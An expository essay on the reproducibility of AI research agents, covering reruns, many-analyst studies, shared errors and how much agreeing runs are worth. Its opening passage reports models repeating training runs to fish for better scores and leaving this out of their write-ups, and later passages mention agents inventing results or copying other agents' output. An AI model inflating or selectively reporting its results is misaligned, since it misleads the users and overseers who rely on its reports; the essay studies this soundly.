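In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, researchers learned more from the agents' transcripts than from the agents' reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new technique for post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's abilities. The group compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for training time, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

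Both models reported inflated results because they had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. For example, if a useless technique's scores are normally distributed around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the baseline. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the repetition would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model being trained, saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

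Replaying the final code might well reproduce the best training run's score, since the model did achieve it. The score is misleading because the reader doesn't know it was selected from multiple attempts, which only the full trace would reveal. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating intentionally or were confused. The distinction makes little difference to someone relying on the result, because the researchers had to check every submission by hand either way.

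Outsiders usually don't have such transcripts. In a survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues found that the developers of 24 runnable systems had released code for 83% of them, but seeds or execution traces for only 38%. Others can use an agent's code to start a new run, but they need the original trace to examine the run behind a published finding.

The files that an agent hands to its user can be incomplete too. Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research prompts to K-Dense BYOK and two competing platforms, Claude Science and Biomni Lab. Only K-Dense BYOK's files included a record of the software environment, and they did so every time. K-Dense was comparing its own product with competitors, but it is easy to check whether the files include such a record. Claude Science used the same language model as K-Dense BYOK, so the difference between them presumably came from the software around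 the model. Claude Science also keeps code and environment details inside its application, so the information may exist even though the delivered files lack it.

### 1,929 evaluations run again

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own software and tests each new version on bug-fixing tasks. Its developers released a replayable archive of 6,006 evaluations of 245 versions, each recording whether one version's fix for one task passed the tests. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the survey, describes rerunning 1,929 of these evaluations six times each. For each evaluation, three runs had four processors and three had a quarter of one. The researchers reused the archived fixes, so no language model was needed, and the 11,574 runs took about 21 seconds each on average.

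The researchers tested whether the new verdicts would change which version was best or how the full system ranked against two reduced variants. They changed neither. But the best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and unstable verdicts narrowed that lead by at most one task. The researchers knew the size of the lead beforehand, and they point out that the test doesn't show whether new verdicts would change a close decision. They also did not repeat the agent's search, in which a different early verdict might have led to different later versions.

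The reruns almost always agreed with one another. With four processors, the three reruns gave different verdicts on only two of the 1,929 evaluations. But all six reruns contradicted the archive on 23 evaluations, or 1.2%. In seven of these, someone had since revised the list of tests that a fix must pass. In nine, the tests needed to reach a web address, but the researchers had cut the replay off from the internet. The remaining seven all concerned one Django task. The archive recorded failures, but every rerun passed, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

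Ding, Tong and colleagues then repeated the evaluations on a second host machine, and those seven disagreements with the archive did not recur. The six earlier reruns had all disagreed with the archive, which had looked like strong evidence that it was wrong, but they had all run on one host. The researchers have not established that the host was the cause, or which verdict is correct. Still, the case shows that agreement among replays in one environment can be less informative than the number of runs suggests. In a further test, freshly rebuilt copies of the software environment changed the majority verdict on 16 evaluations.

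The researchers also nearly replayed the wrong version of some fixes. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes an agent's edits to the test files before it grades a fix, so the archived fix can differ from the one its developers tested. The researchers found the discrepancy by comparing file sizes and checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Grading the old logs again reproduced 5,999 of the 6,006 archived verdicts but would not have revealed the discrepancy.

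A replay can also fail because it supplies the wrong packages. In a separate experiment, Ding, Tong and colleagues tested fixes that a benchmark had already accepted, working offline with only the packages that the benchmark's reference solution required. Six of 15 fixes failed every time, then passed every time once the researchers added the missing packages. They had picked tasks where this was likely, so the proportion doesn't show how common the problem is. The stored record of the tutoring finding should therefore include the packages that the agent used rather than those a standard solution would use.

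### Drummond's objection and Peng's minimum standard

Computer scientists debated the value of such checks well before agents could do research. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argued that rerunning an author's code is a poor substitute for what scientists do. (He called exact repetition "replicability", the reverse of the National Academies' later usage.) His example is the speed of light. In 1676 Ole Rømer used the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io to infer that light has a finite speed, but many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit. More than fifty years later, James Bradley reached the same conclusion from small shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Bradley's evidence persuaded most scientists because it was so different from Rømer's. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the alternative explanations.

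Drummond concluded that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more it adds. In his view, exact repetition adds the least and serves at best as a check for fraud. He thought fraud was too rare in machine learning to justify the work of preparing and reviewing everyone's files. *Where next for the reproducibility agenda in computational biology?* similarly complains that researchers have mainly pursued exact numerical agreement and paid too little attention to whether conclusions hold up under other methods.

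Addressing the same question as Drummond, Peng (2011), in *Reproducible Research in Computational Science*, defended sharing code and data as a minimum standard when full replication isn't possible. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a vast survey of the northern sky, would be hard to repeat, and a study that follows people exposed to pollution for years may finish too late to inform a regulation. In such cases, rerunning the existing analysis may be the only check available. At the journal *Biostatistics*, Peng reported, an editor ran the authors' code on their data and marked the article with an "R" if the results matched. Five of 125 articles earned an "R" in the policy's first two years. Peng said the mark did not guarantee a correct result, but he thought access to the code was critical for tracking down bugs.

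Peng and Drummond disagreed less about the facts than about what to do. In *Reproducible Research* (2012), Peng responded to a later article by Drummond, writing that he more or less agreed with all the objections but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Evidence-based Data Analysis* (2013), Peng also conceded that the reproducibility check comes only after publication, when the mistakes have already happened.

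Agents strengthen Peng's case. Software can save the trace as the agent works, which spares the researcher much of the labour that worried Drummond, and a laboratory can replay the analysis before anyone reads the report. Replay is also more useful as a check for false reporting if false reporting is common. Brueckner and colleagues summarise an earlier test of nine leading models on real scientific requests, in which AI judges found that the models claimed too much in 31.4% of assessments. That figure doesn't measure fraud, and replay would catch only some of the cases, but it makes it hard to trust an agent's account of its own work.

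Drummond's argument about evidence still applies, however easy the check becomes. To learn whether the tutoring result depends on deleting the dropouts, someone has to let that choice vary between runs.

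## What fresh-seed reruns measure

A fresh-seed rerun lets the agent decide again what to do about the dropouts. Suppose a laboratory gives the tutoring task to the same agent ten times, and eight of the ten reports conclude that the data support the hypothesis. The ten runs give an estimate of

q = Pr(a run reports "supported" | this agent, this prompt, these data)

where the vertical bar reads "given". The estimate is 80%, and it describes how often the agent reaches the conclusion. It is easy to misread as the probability that tutoring raises scores, which is a different quantity. An agent that always deletes the dropouts could have q = 100% even if tutoring did nothing. An agent with a very small table could have q = 10% even if tutoring worked, because a sound analysis of so few pupils would usually be inconclusive. How much the agreement should change a reader's belief depends on how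 often the agent would also have agreed on a false claim.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Researchers studied this kind of variation in people before they studied it in agents. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams with a total of 61 analysts used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, which means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players.

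The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other variables that an analysis adjusts for. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, and other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work each explained little of the spread in results.

Twenty of the 29 teams, or 69%, found evidence of bias, but that is not the probability that referees are biased. The proportion might have been different if the organisers had recruited more economists or fewer psychologists, with no change in how referees behave. All 29 teams also relied on the same records, so any errors in the ratings of players' skin tone would have affected every team's analysis.

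Such disagreement is common. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* examined one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five people reanalysed the original data for each claim, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, within a tolerance.

### 4,946 analyses by agents

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with agents. The researchers used the soccer data and two other datasets. In data from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, the agents tested whether the assistance makes programmers slower. In a long-running survey of American voters, they tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset, so that agents couldn't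 disagree merely by answering different questions. The agents chose everything else, including how to clean the data, which covariates to include and which model to fit.

Four models did the work: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all of them older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model worked under five "personas", which were different versions of the prompt. Because some early runs had reported invented results, and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data, the researchers had a separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run. The auditor checked whether the reported numbers came from the code and whether the method suited the study's design. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed, or 67%. The failure rate depended heavily on the persona:

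| Persona | What the prompt asked for | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Standard | A rigorous analysis, with no stated expectation | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, more forcefully, and without disclosing it in the report | 57% |

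The runs that passed still produced different results. In the voter survey, they differed even on the direction of the effect because of ordinary choices, such as how many covariates to include and whether to pool several election years.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points in the voter survey and 66 in the programming trial. This is the clearest evidence that q isn't the probability that a claim is true, because only the prompt changed between personas, and rewording a prompt can't make a hypothesis more likely.

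The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Most of the movement came from the two personas that told the agent to search for support. Merely telling it to expect a true or a false hypothesis had a modest effect, so a researcher who mentions in passing what they hope to find may have little influence on the result.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a larger effect of belief alone. They told agents to analyse the data rigorously and gave each one a short statement of belief, for example for or against immigration. The agents then tested whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, a question 42 human teams had already studied. The average effects reported by pro-immigration and anti-immigration human teams differed by 0.028. The agents' gap was 0.020, or 72% of that. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration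 had no relation to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

The two experiments may differ because their agents searched different amounts. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit ten models in each of ten rounds, then choose one of the hundred to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results. The gap grew from round to round and widened again when the agents chose which model to report. An agent that fits only a few models has fewer chances to drift in this way.

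### The choices on which runs divide

The tutoring agent's ten estimates would probably fall into groups rather than spread evenly around an average. For example, the runs that deleted the dropouts might give estimates near 0.42, and the runs that kept them might give estimates near 0.25.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found groups of this kind. They gave six models a task that a junior analyst might get: combine twelve yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, work out how often each department reappoints people, and fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments. With two styles of prompt, four temperature settings and ten repetitions of each combination, they made 480 attempts. (The models wrote their scripts without seeing any output, so they were not agents in the full sense.)

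The slopes of the fitted lines formed distinct clusters, which Cui and Alexander traced mainly to how the scripts prepared the data. Some scripts left out files, read the years differently, or kept records that lacked a department name. When several records tied in the sorting order, the scripts ordered them differently, which changed which one counted as the reappointment. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but a few found one strong enough to change the conclusion.

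In the same study, Gemini Flash 3 made the same mistake in all 40 attempts when the researchers split the task into five prompts. It handled the file paths incorrectly and failed at the second step. When it was given the whole task in one prompt, it completed every attempt. A researcher who had tried only the five-prompt version could have concluded from 40 consistent runs that the model couldn't do the task.

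Finding where runs diverge is harder when agents can choose their own methods and each writes hundreds of lines of code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that uses language models, with human review, to extract the decisions from scripts and group them into forks. A fork is a question for which an analyst must choose one of several answers. The system found 317 forks across 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 analyses by the original human teams.

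Most forks came up in only a few analyses, or had one answer that nearly everyone chose. To find the contested ones, Balaji and colleagues computed an effective number of options,

1 / Σ s_i²

where s_i is the share of analyses that take option i. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.2. Seventeen forks had more than 1.5 effective options and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

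How to calculate the standard errors, the usual measure of an estimate's precision, was the fork most strongly associated with the verdict. Its contribution was nearly three times that of the next fork. Two runs can therefore produce the same estimate of an effect but different verdicts on whether the data support it. In the tutoring example, pupils at the same school tend to be similar. A run that accounts for this would give a wider margin of error for the same 0.42, and its verdict might be that the result is inconclusive.

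This analysis of forks has limits. The agents were not assigned their choices at random, so an effect attributed to a fork may come from another choice that usually accompanies it. Balaji and colleagues also used the forks to predict the verdicts of held-out analyses, and the forks accounted for about 29% of the variation. The set of forks changes somewhat between runs of the system. Ten runs on identical input produced between roughly 281 and 317 forks, but the common ones were stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build also appeared in a second.

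Readers who had just the agents' written reports would have missed much of this, because they could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the code.

Sometimes a single choice of method accounts for nearly all the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a large stock-market fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variance between agents on trading volume. Averaging one agent from each group would give a rise of about 0.75% a year, which neither measure supports, so reporting the two groups separately is more informative.

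Gao and Xiao also concluded that reruns are an inefficient way to find such choices, because most agents rediscover the same ones. They instead had one agent list the possible choices, a second agent reject the indefensible ones, and a script run the remaining combinations. Doing this for ten published papers cost a median of $56 per paper. The share of valid combinations that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result ranged from zero to 78%. That share isn't the probability that a claim is true either, because it gives every combination equal weight, however similar some are, and omits any choice the first agent didn't list. Unlike q, though, it doesn't depend on how often an agent picks each option.

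### How precisely ten runs estimate q

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about q. For eight successes in ten, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval from about 44% to 97%. The lower end is the value of q at which eight or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which eight or fewer would. The tutoring agent might therefore reach its conclusion in fewer than half of all runs. Even with ten successes in ten, the interval would extend down to 69%. If the laboratory made 100 runs and 80 supported the hypothesis, the interval would narrow to 71% to 87%.

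The calculation assumes that each run is a separate draw from the same agent. This fails if the provider updates the model between runs, or if the runs can see one another. In Gao and Xiao's early trials, agents found other agents' output on the machine and copied it, so the researchers had to isolate them. In a later stage, the researchers showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Many agents switched to the measures in those reports, and the spread fell by 80–99% within the groups that were converging. On trading volume, however, most of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares and vice versa, which suggests that they were imitating more than analyzing.

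With proper isolation, more runs will estimate q as precisely as the laboratory likes. They won't turn it into an estimate of anything else.

### What twenty runs are worth

The same limit applies to the size of an effect, and there one can put numbers on it. Suppose that three things push the tutoring estimate away from the true effect:

- the data: another set of pupils would have given another result, with a standard deviation of 0.05;
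- the model and prompt: every run of this agent shares certain habits, which another model or prompt would change, with a standard deviation of 0.04;
- the run: the agent's choices vary from one run to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

The figures are invented but plausible for an effect of 0.42. If the three errors are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Averaging n runs divides only the last one by n, because the runs share the data, the model and the prompt:

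total error = √(0.05² + 0.04² + 0.06²/n)

With one run this comes to 0.088. With twenty it is 0.065, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave 0.064.

Another way to express this is to ask how many fully independent runs would give the same precision, where each independent run has new pupils and a new model and prompt as well. The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the errors of two runs, which is the shared part of the variance divided by the whole:

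ρ = (0.05² + 0.04²) / (0.05² + 0.04² + 0.06²) = 0.53

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Runs of the same agent | Total error | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 1.9 |

Twenty runs provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more runs cannot raise that figure above 1/ρ, or about 1.9. Most of the benefit comes from the first five runs. Twenty fully independent runs would have reduced the error to 0.020.

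A researcher who overlooks the shared part and uses only the scatter among the twenty estimates would divide 0.06 by the square root of 20, get 0.013, and report an effect of 0.42 give or take 0.03, when the margin should be about 0.13.

Fresh-seed reruns are technical replicates of an analysis. In biology, technical replicates are repeated measurements of the same sample, such as twenty readings of one blood sample from one mouse. Averaging the readings removes most of the instrument's random error but gives almost no information about how mice differ. That requires biological replicates, meaning more mice. Reruns are useful when an agent is noisy, as agents often are, but counting them as independent samples would mislead readers, just as reporting twenty readings from one mouse as "n = 20" would.

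The laboratory can estimate two of the three parts from what it already has. The regression's standard error estimates the part due to the data, if the analysis is sound, and the reruns estimate the part due to the run. To see the part due to the model and prompt, the laboratory has to change one of them.

Gao and Xiao's experiment suggests that this part can be large. Of the agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% measured market efficiency with a statistic called autocorrelation, while all 50 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 used a different one, the variance ratio. Someone who reran only the Opus agent would have seen complete agreement on the method and no sign that there was a choice to make. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 35 agents built on OpenAI models, 34 measured trading volume in shares. Their estimates therefore varied much less (an interquartile range of 1.7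 percentage points a year, against 10.7 for the Claude agents), though the question was just as ambiguous.

Even agents running on different models can all make the same analytical choice. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions worked with relative changes. The prompt may have encouraged the agents to fit straight lines.

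If the laboratory divided its twenty tutoring runs equally among five models with unrelated tendencies, the total error would fall from 0.065 to 0.055, but the error from the pupils would remain.

Miao and colleagues similarly separate sampling uncertainty, which comes from the data, from analysis-space uncertainty, which comes from the choice of analysis. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, all of which had passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. For that question, the choice of analysis mattered more than the sample. The exact ratio depends on which agents and personas produced the analyses, and an agent that kept making the same choices would have made the range look narrower.

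### Systems that rerun their own work

*CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes experiments about AI agents, writes the code and runs it. Because the same plan often led to different code, the system builds each experiment five times from scratch and compares the outcomes. It labels an idea "consistent" if at least four of the five builds agree on whether the results support the hypothesis, "limited" if two or fewer builds finish, and "mixed" otherwise.

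The researchers attempted 250 builds of 50 ideas. Only 41% of the builds finished, an average of about two per idea, so many ideas can't have had the four finished builds that a "consistent" rating requires. The models were from 2024, and current ones would presumably finish more often.

The system used a looser rule to choose which ideas people should look at. It flagged any idea that gave an interesting result in at least one of its five builds, and 19 qualified. This is reasonable for a first screening, but it lets through many chance results. If a useless idea has a 5% probability of looking good in any one build, it has a 23% probability (1 − 0.95⁵) of looking good in at least one of five.

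Three outside reviewers then read the system's 19 papers, and a majority approved 13 of them. One of the researchers examined the code for those 13, repeated the experiments with larger samples, and rejected seven. Three of the effects disappeared in the larger samples. Another paper reported that an agent did better when it built and verified a graph of its surroundings, but the agent never used the graph it built and picked its actions at random. The researcher found this error by reading the code. Rebuilding the experiment could also have exposed it if the new version had implemented the idea correctly.

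CodeScientist's repetitions have one advantage over reruns of the tutoring analysis, because each build repeats the experiment and so usually collects new data as well as making new choices. Some of the error that the tutoring runs share would then differ between builds and average out. But each build has few trials, so chance findings are still likely, as the three vanished effects show.

Robin, a system for finding new drug treatments, repeats only the analysis. People carry out the laboratory experiment and upload the data. According to *Robin* (2025), the system can then start ten separate runs of its data-analysis agent, Finch, and combine their findings into a consensus by meta-analysis. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes Robin as using eight runs.

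Merging runs like this is a good way to deal with an erratic analyst, and *Robin* reports that the consensus is highly consistent. The variance calculation shows that such consistency is expected even if the consensus is wrong. With the tutoring figures, an average of ten runs would vary by only 0.019 from one set of ten to the next. Two such averages would nearly always agree closely, but both could be off by the 0.064 error they share.

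The word "meta-analysis" can also mislead here. In medicine, it usually means combining trials that recruited different patients, so each trial adds new information about the treatment. Ten analyses of one experiment all use the same data, so combining them with formulas meant for separate trials would make the margin of error much too small.

### Reporting only the favourable runs

Everything so far assumes that the reader hears about all the runs. Suppose the tutoring agent supports the hypothesis in only 30% of runs. A researcher who runs it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable report, and could publish that report as if it came from the only run. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, a run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so ten runs would cost about $17.

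The published report might contain nothing wrong. Its script would reproduce the stated number, and a reviewer might find the method acceptable. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer examine 160 final analyses from agents with opposing beliefs, and 86% passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the 160 and approved 31 by majority. The reviewers judged whether each analysis had a major error, but they couldn't tell how many others the agent had tried first.

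The remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and report every one, including runs that crashed or that an auditor rejected, with the reasons. Before the first run, the laboratory would write down the number of runs, the model and prompt, and how it will summarise the results. Fixing the number also prevents the researcher from stopping as soon as the results look good. If the laboratory deposited this plan with a journal beforehand, others could check that it was followed.

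The plan has to specify the prompt, because a researcher could otherwise try several prompts privately and then announce ten runs with the one most likely to give the desired result. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an agent's analysis should disclose the exact prompts, just as they would the code and data. Even with a fixed prompt, a researcher could choose the model in the same way. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers and looking at the whole distribution of results.

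Reruns can also help check a published finding. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analyzed the soccer data, and let the agents make any choices it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference in that case. If the estimates had scattered, the result would have depended on something the team hadn't written down.

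None of this prevents selection inside a run. If the agent reports the most striking of many fitted models every time, publishing all ten reports won't help, so the laboratory has to keep the traces as well. Miao and colleagues use logs of every fitted model to measure how unusual a reported result is. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the logged ones, their "m-value" is

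m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

A result in the middle of the collection of agents' analyses has an m-value near 1, and one at the edge has an m-value near 0. For example, one human team reported a strong negative effect of immigration, more than twelve standard errors from zero, which is far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its m-value was only 0.03 because few of the agents' analyses came out as extreme.

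On that question, 13.5% of all human results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% that random selection would give. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It might also mean that people analyse such data differently from agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried.

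## How much agreement is worth when runs can share an error

Suppose all ten of the laboratory's reruns report that tutoring raises scores. It is natural to count the ten reports as ten pieces of evidence, and the reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. A run is more likely to report "supported" if the claim is true than if it is false.
2. Given the truth, the runs err independently, so a mistake in one run makes a mistake in another no more likely.
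3. Each agreeing run therefore multiplies the evidence for the claim by the same factor.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any objection must be to their assumptions about agents. Most of the problems come from the assumption that runs are independent.

### The arithmetic for independent runs

A likelihood ratio states how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a run says yes with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false. One yes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so for n agreeing runs

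LR(n) = 0.9ⁿ / 0.2ⁿ = 4.5ⁿ

Five runs give a likelihood ratio of 4.5⁵, or about 1,845. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it. A reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.30 started with odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1,845 gives odds of about 791 to 1, or a probability of about 0.999.

### How often agents say yes when there is nothing to find

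The 4.5 is an invented figure, and current agents may fall short of it. Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured both probabilities with simulated stock-market data, where the right answer was known. Each sample contained 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors. In some samples one candidate predicted returns, explaining at most 1% of their variance, and in the others none did. The agent could build a forecasting model and had to say whether the model would beat the historical average.

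| Model behind the agent | Yes, with no real predictor | Yes, with a real predictor (1% of variance) | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 74% | about 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | about 3.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42% | 84% | about 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 44% | about 1.1 |

So the premise that an agent's yes depends on whether the claim is true holds for the three commercial agents but barely holds for the small open-weight one. With a likelihood ratio of 2, five independent runs that all said yes would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 32 instead of 1,845, and the reader would end with a probability of 0.93.

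An ordinary regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, detected a signal in 8% of the samples without one and 56% of the samples with one, a ratio of 7. The agents accepted weaker evidence than the test, but they weren't necessarily worse at telling signal from noise. When Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false alarms as the agents, the commercial agents did about as well as the test.

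The ratio also depends on the prompt. Liu added a sentence telling the agents to say yes only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after allowing for everything they had tried. Opus's false alarm rate fell to about 4% and its detection rate to 45%, which raised the ratio to about 12. Sol gave no false alarms, but it detected only 6% of the real predictors.

### Errors with a common cause

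Liu also ran each agent three times on some of the samples. Twenty of these samples had no signal, and Opus gave the same verdict all three times on 80% of them, Sol on 85% and Terra on 70%. If the runs had erred independently at the rates in the table, the figures would have been roughly 31%, 60% and 27%.

The likely reason is that the runs shared their data. Among eight useless candidates, one will often look predictive by luck, and in 51% of the comparable signal-free samples the best candidate passed an uncorrected 5% test. Every rerun is given the same data, with the same lucky candidate. In an exploratory analysis, differences between runs on the same sample accounted for only 26% of the variance in Opus's verdicts. If the other 74% is common to the runs, the formula for the effective number of runs implies that even unlimited reruns would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

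Runs can also share an error because they use the same model. Most of the measurements here come from exam-style questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to research tasks. Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 answers, in batches of 50 to the same question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the majority answer from GPT-4.1, now an old model, was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers agreed. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini were less consistent but about as accurate. Agreement was weakly correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical questions. When all eight samples gave the same answer, it was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard tests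 and 79% of the time on a much harder one.

Step-by-step reasoning, on which agents rely heavily, seems to make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and measured the probability that two wrong answers to a question coincide:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger model on the science questions. Voting still helped on one mathematics test, where taking the majority of eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. The reasoning models made fewer errors before voting.

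A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any two runs that get it wrong will agree. Two runs that both return 0.42 are better evidence than two that both return "supported", unless the runs that returned 0.42 share the step that produced the number.

### One flaw that every run shares

We can account for a shared error by adding a probability c that some flaw makes every run return "yes" whether or not the claim is true. In the tutoring example, the flaw might be that the agent always deletes the dropouts, and c is the reader's estimate of the chance that something like this has happened.

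If the claim is true, n runs can all say yes in two ways. Either the flaw is present, with probability c, or it is absent and each run says yes anyway, with probability (1 − c) × 0.9ⁿ. If the claim is false, 0.2 takes the place of 0.9. The likelihood ratio becomes

LR(n) = [c + (1 − c)0.9ⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)0.2ⁿ]

With c = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.30, unanimous runs have these effects:

| Runs, all saying yes | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a possible flaw | Probability that the claim is true | Probability of the flaw |
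|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 91 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 6.3 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 4.1 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 11.6 trillion | 2.1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The last two columns allow for the shared flaw. With it included, five agreeing runs raise the claim's probability from 0.30 to only 0.73, instead of 0.999. After the third agreeing run, each additional one lowers the probability, and after twenty it is lower than it was after one.

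The decline comes from the 0.9 because even when tutoring works and the analysis is sound, one run in ten returns no. Ten such runs are therefore unanimous only 35% of the time, and twenty only 12%. With the flaw, every run returns yes, so a long series of unanimous yeses is more likely under the flaw than under a sound analysis of a true claim.

How far this matters in practice depends on the agent. If a sound run always recognised a true claim, the 0.9 would become 1 and the ratio would never fall. It would still have a ceiling. The top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't be less than c, so

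LR(n) ≤ 1/c

for any number of runs. With c = 0.1 the ceiling is 10. The ceiling matters more than the decline, because it needs no assumption about how often sound runs succeed.

Raising a reader's probability that the claim is true from 0.30 to 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of about 44. Agreement alone can provide that only if the reader puts the chance of a shared flaw below 2.3%. A panel of different models has a similar limit. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) calls the chance that a whole panel settles on one wrong answer its "shared-error floor".

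### Witnesses, judges and prime numbers

The formula is a version of one in *Too good to be true* by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), who studied how a rare hidden failure affects unanimous evidence. In one example, a police line-up, they estimate from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

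Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had 23 judges for most capital cases, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. The Talmud explains the rule by court procedure, which required the judges to postpone sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, but acknowledge that judges who talk to one another don't vote independently.

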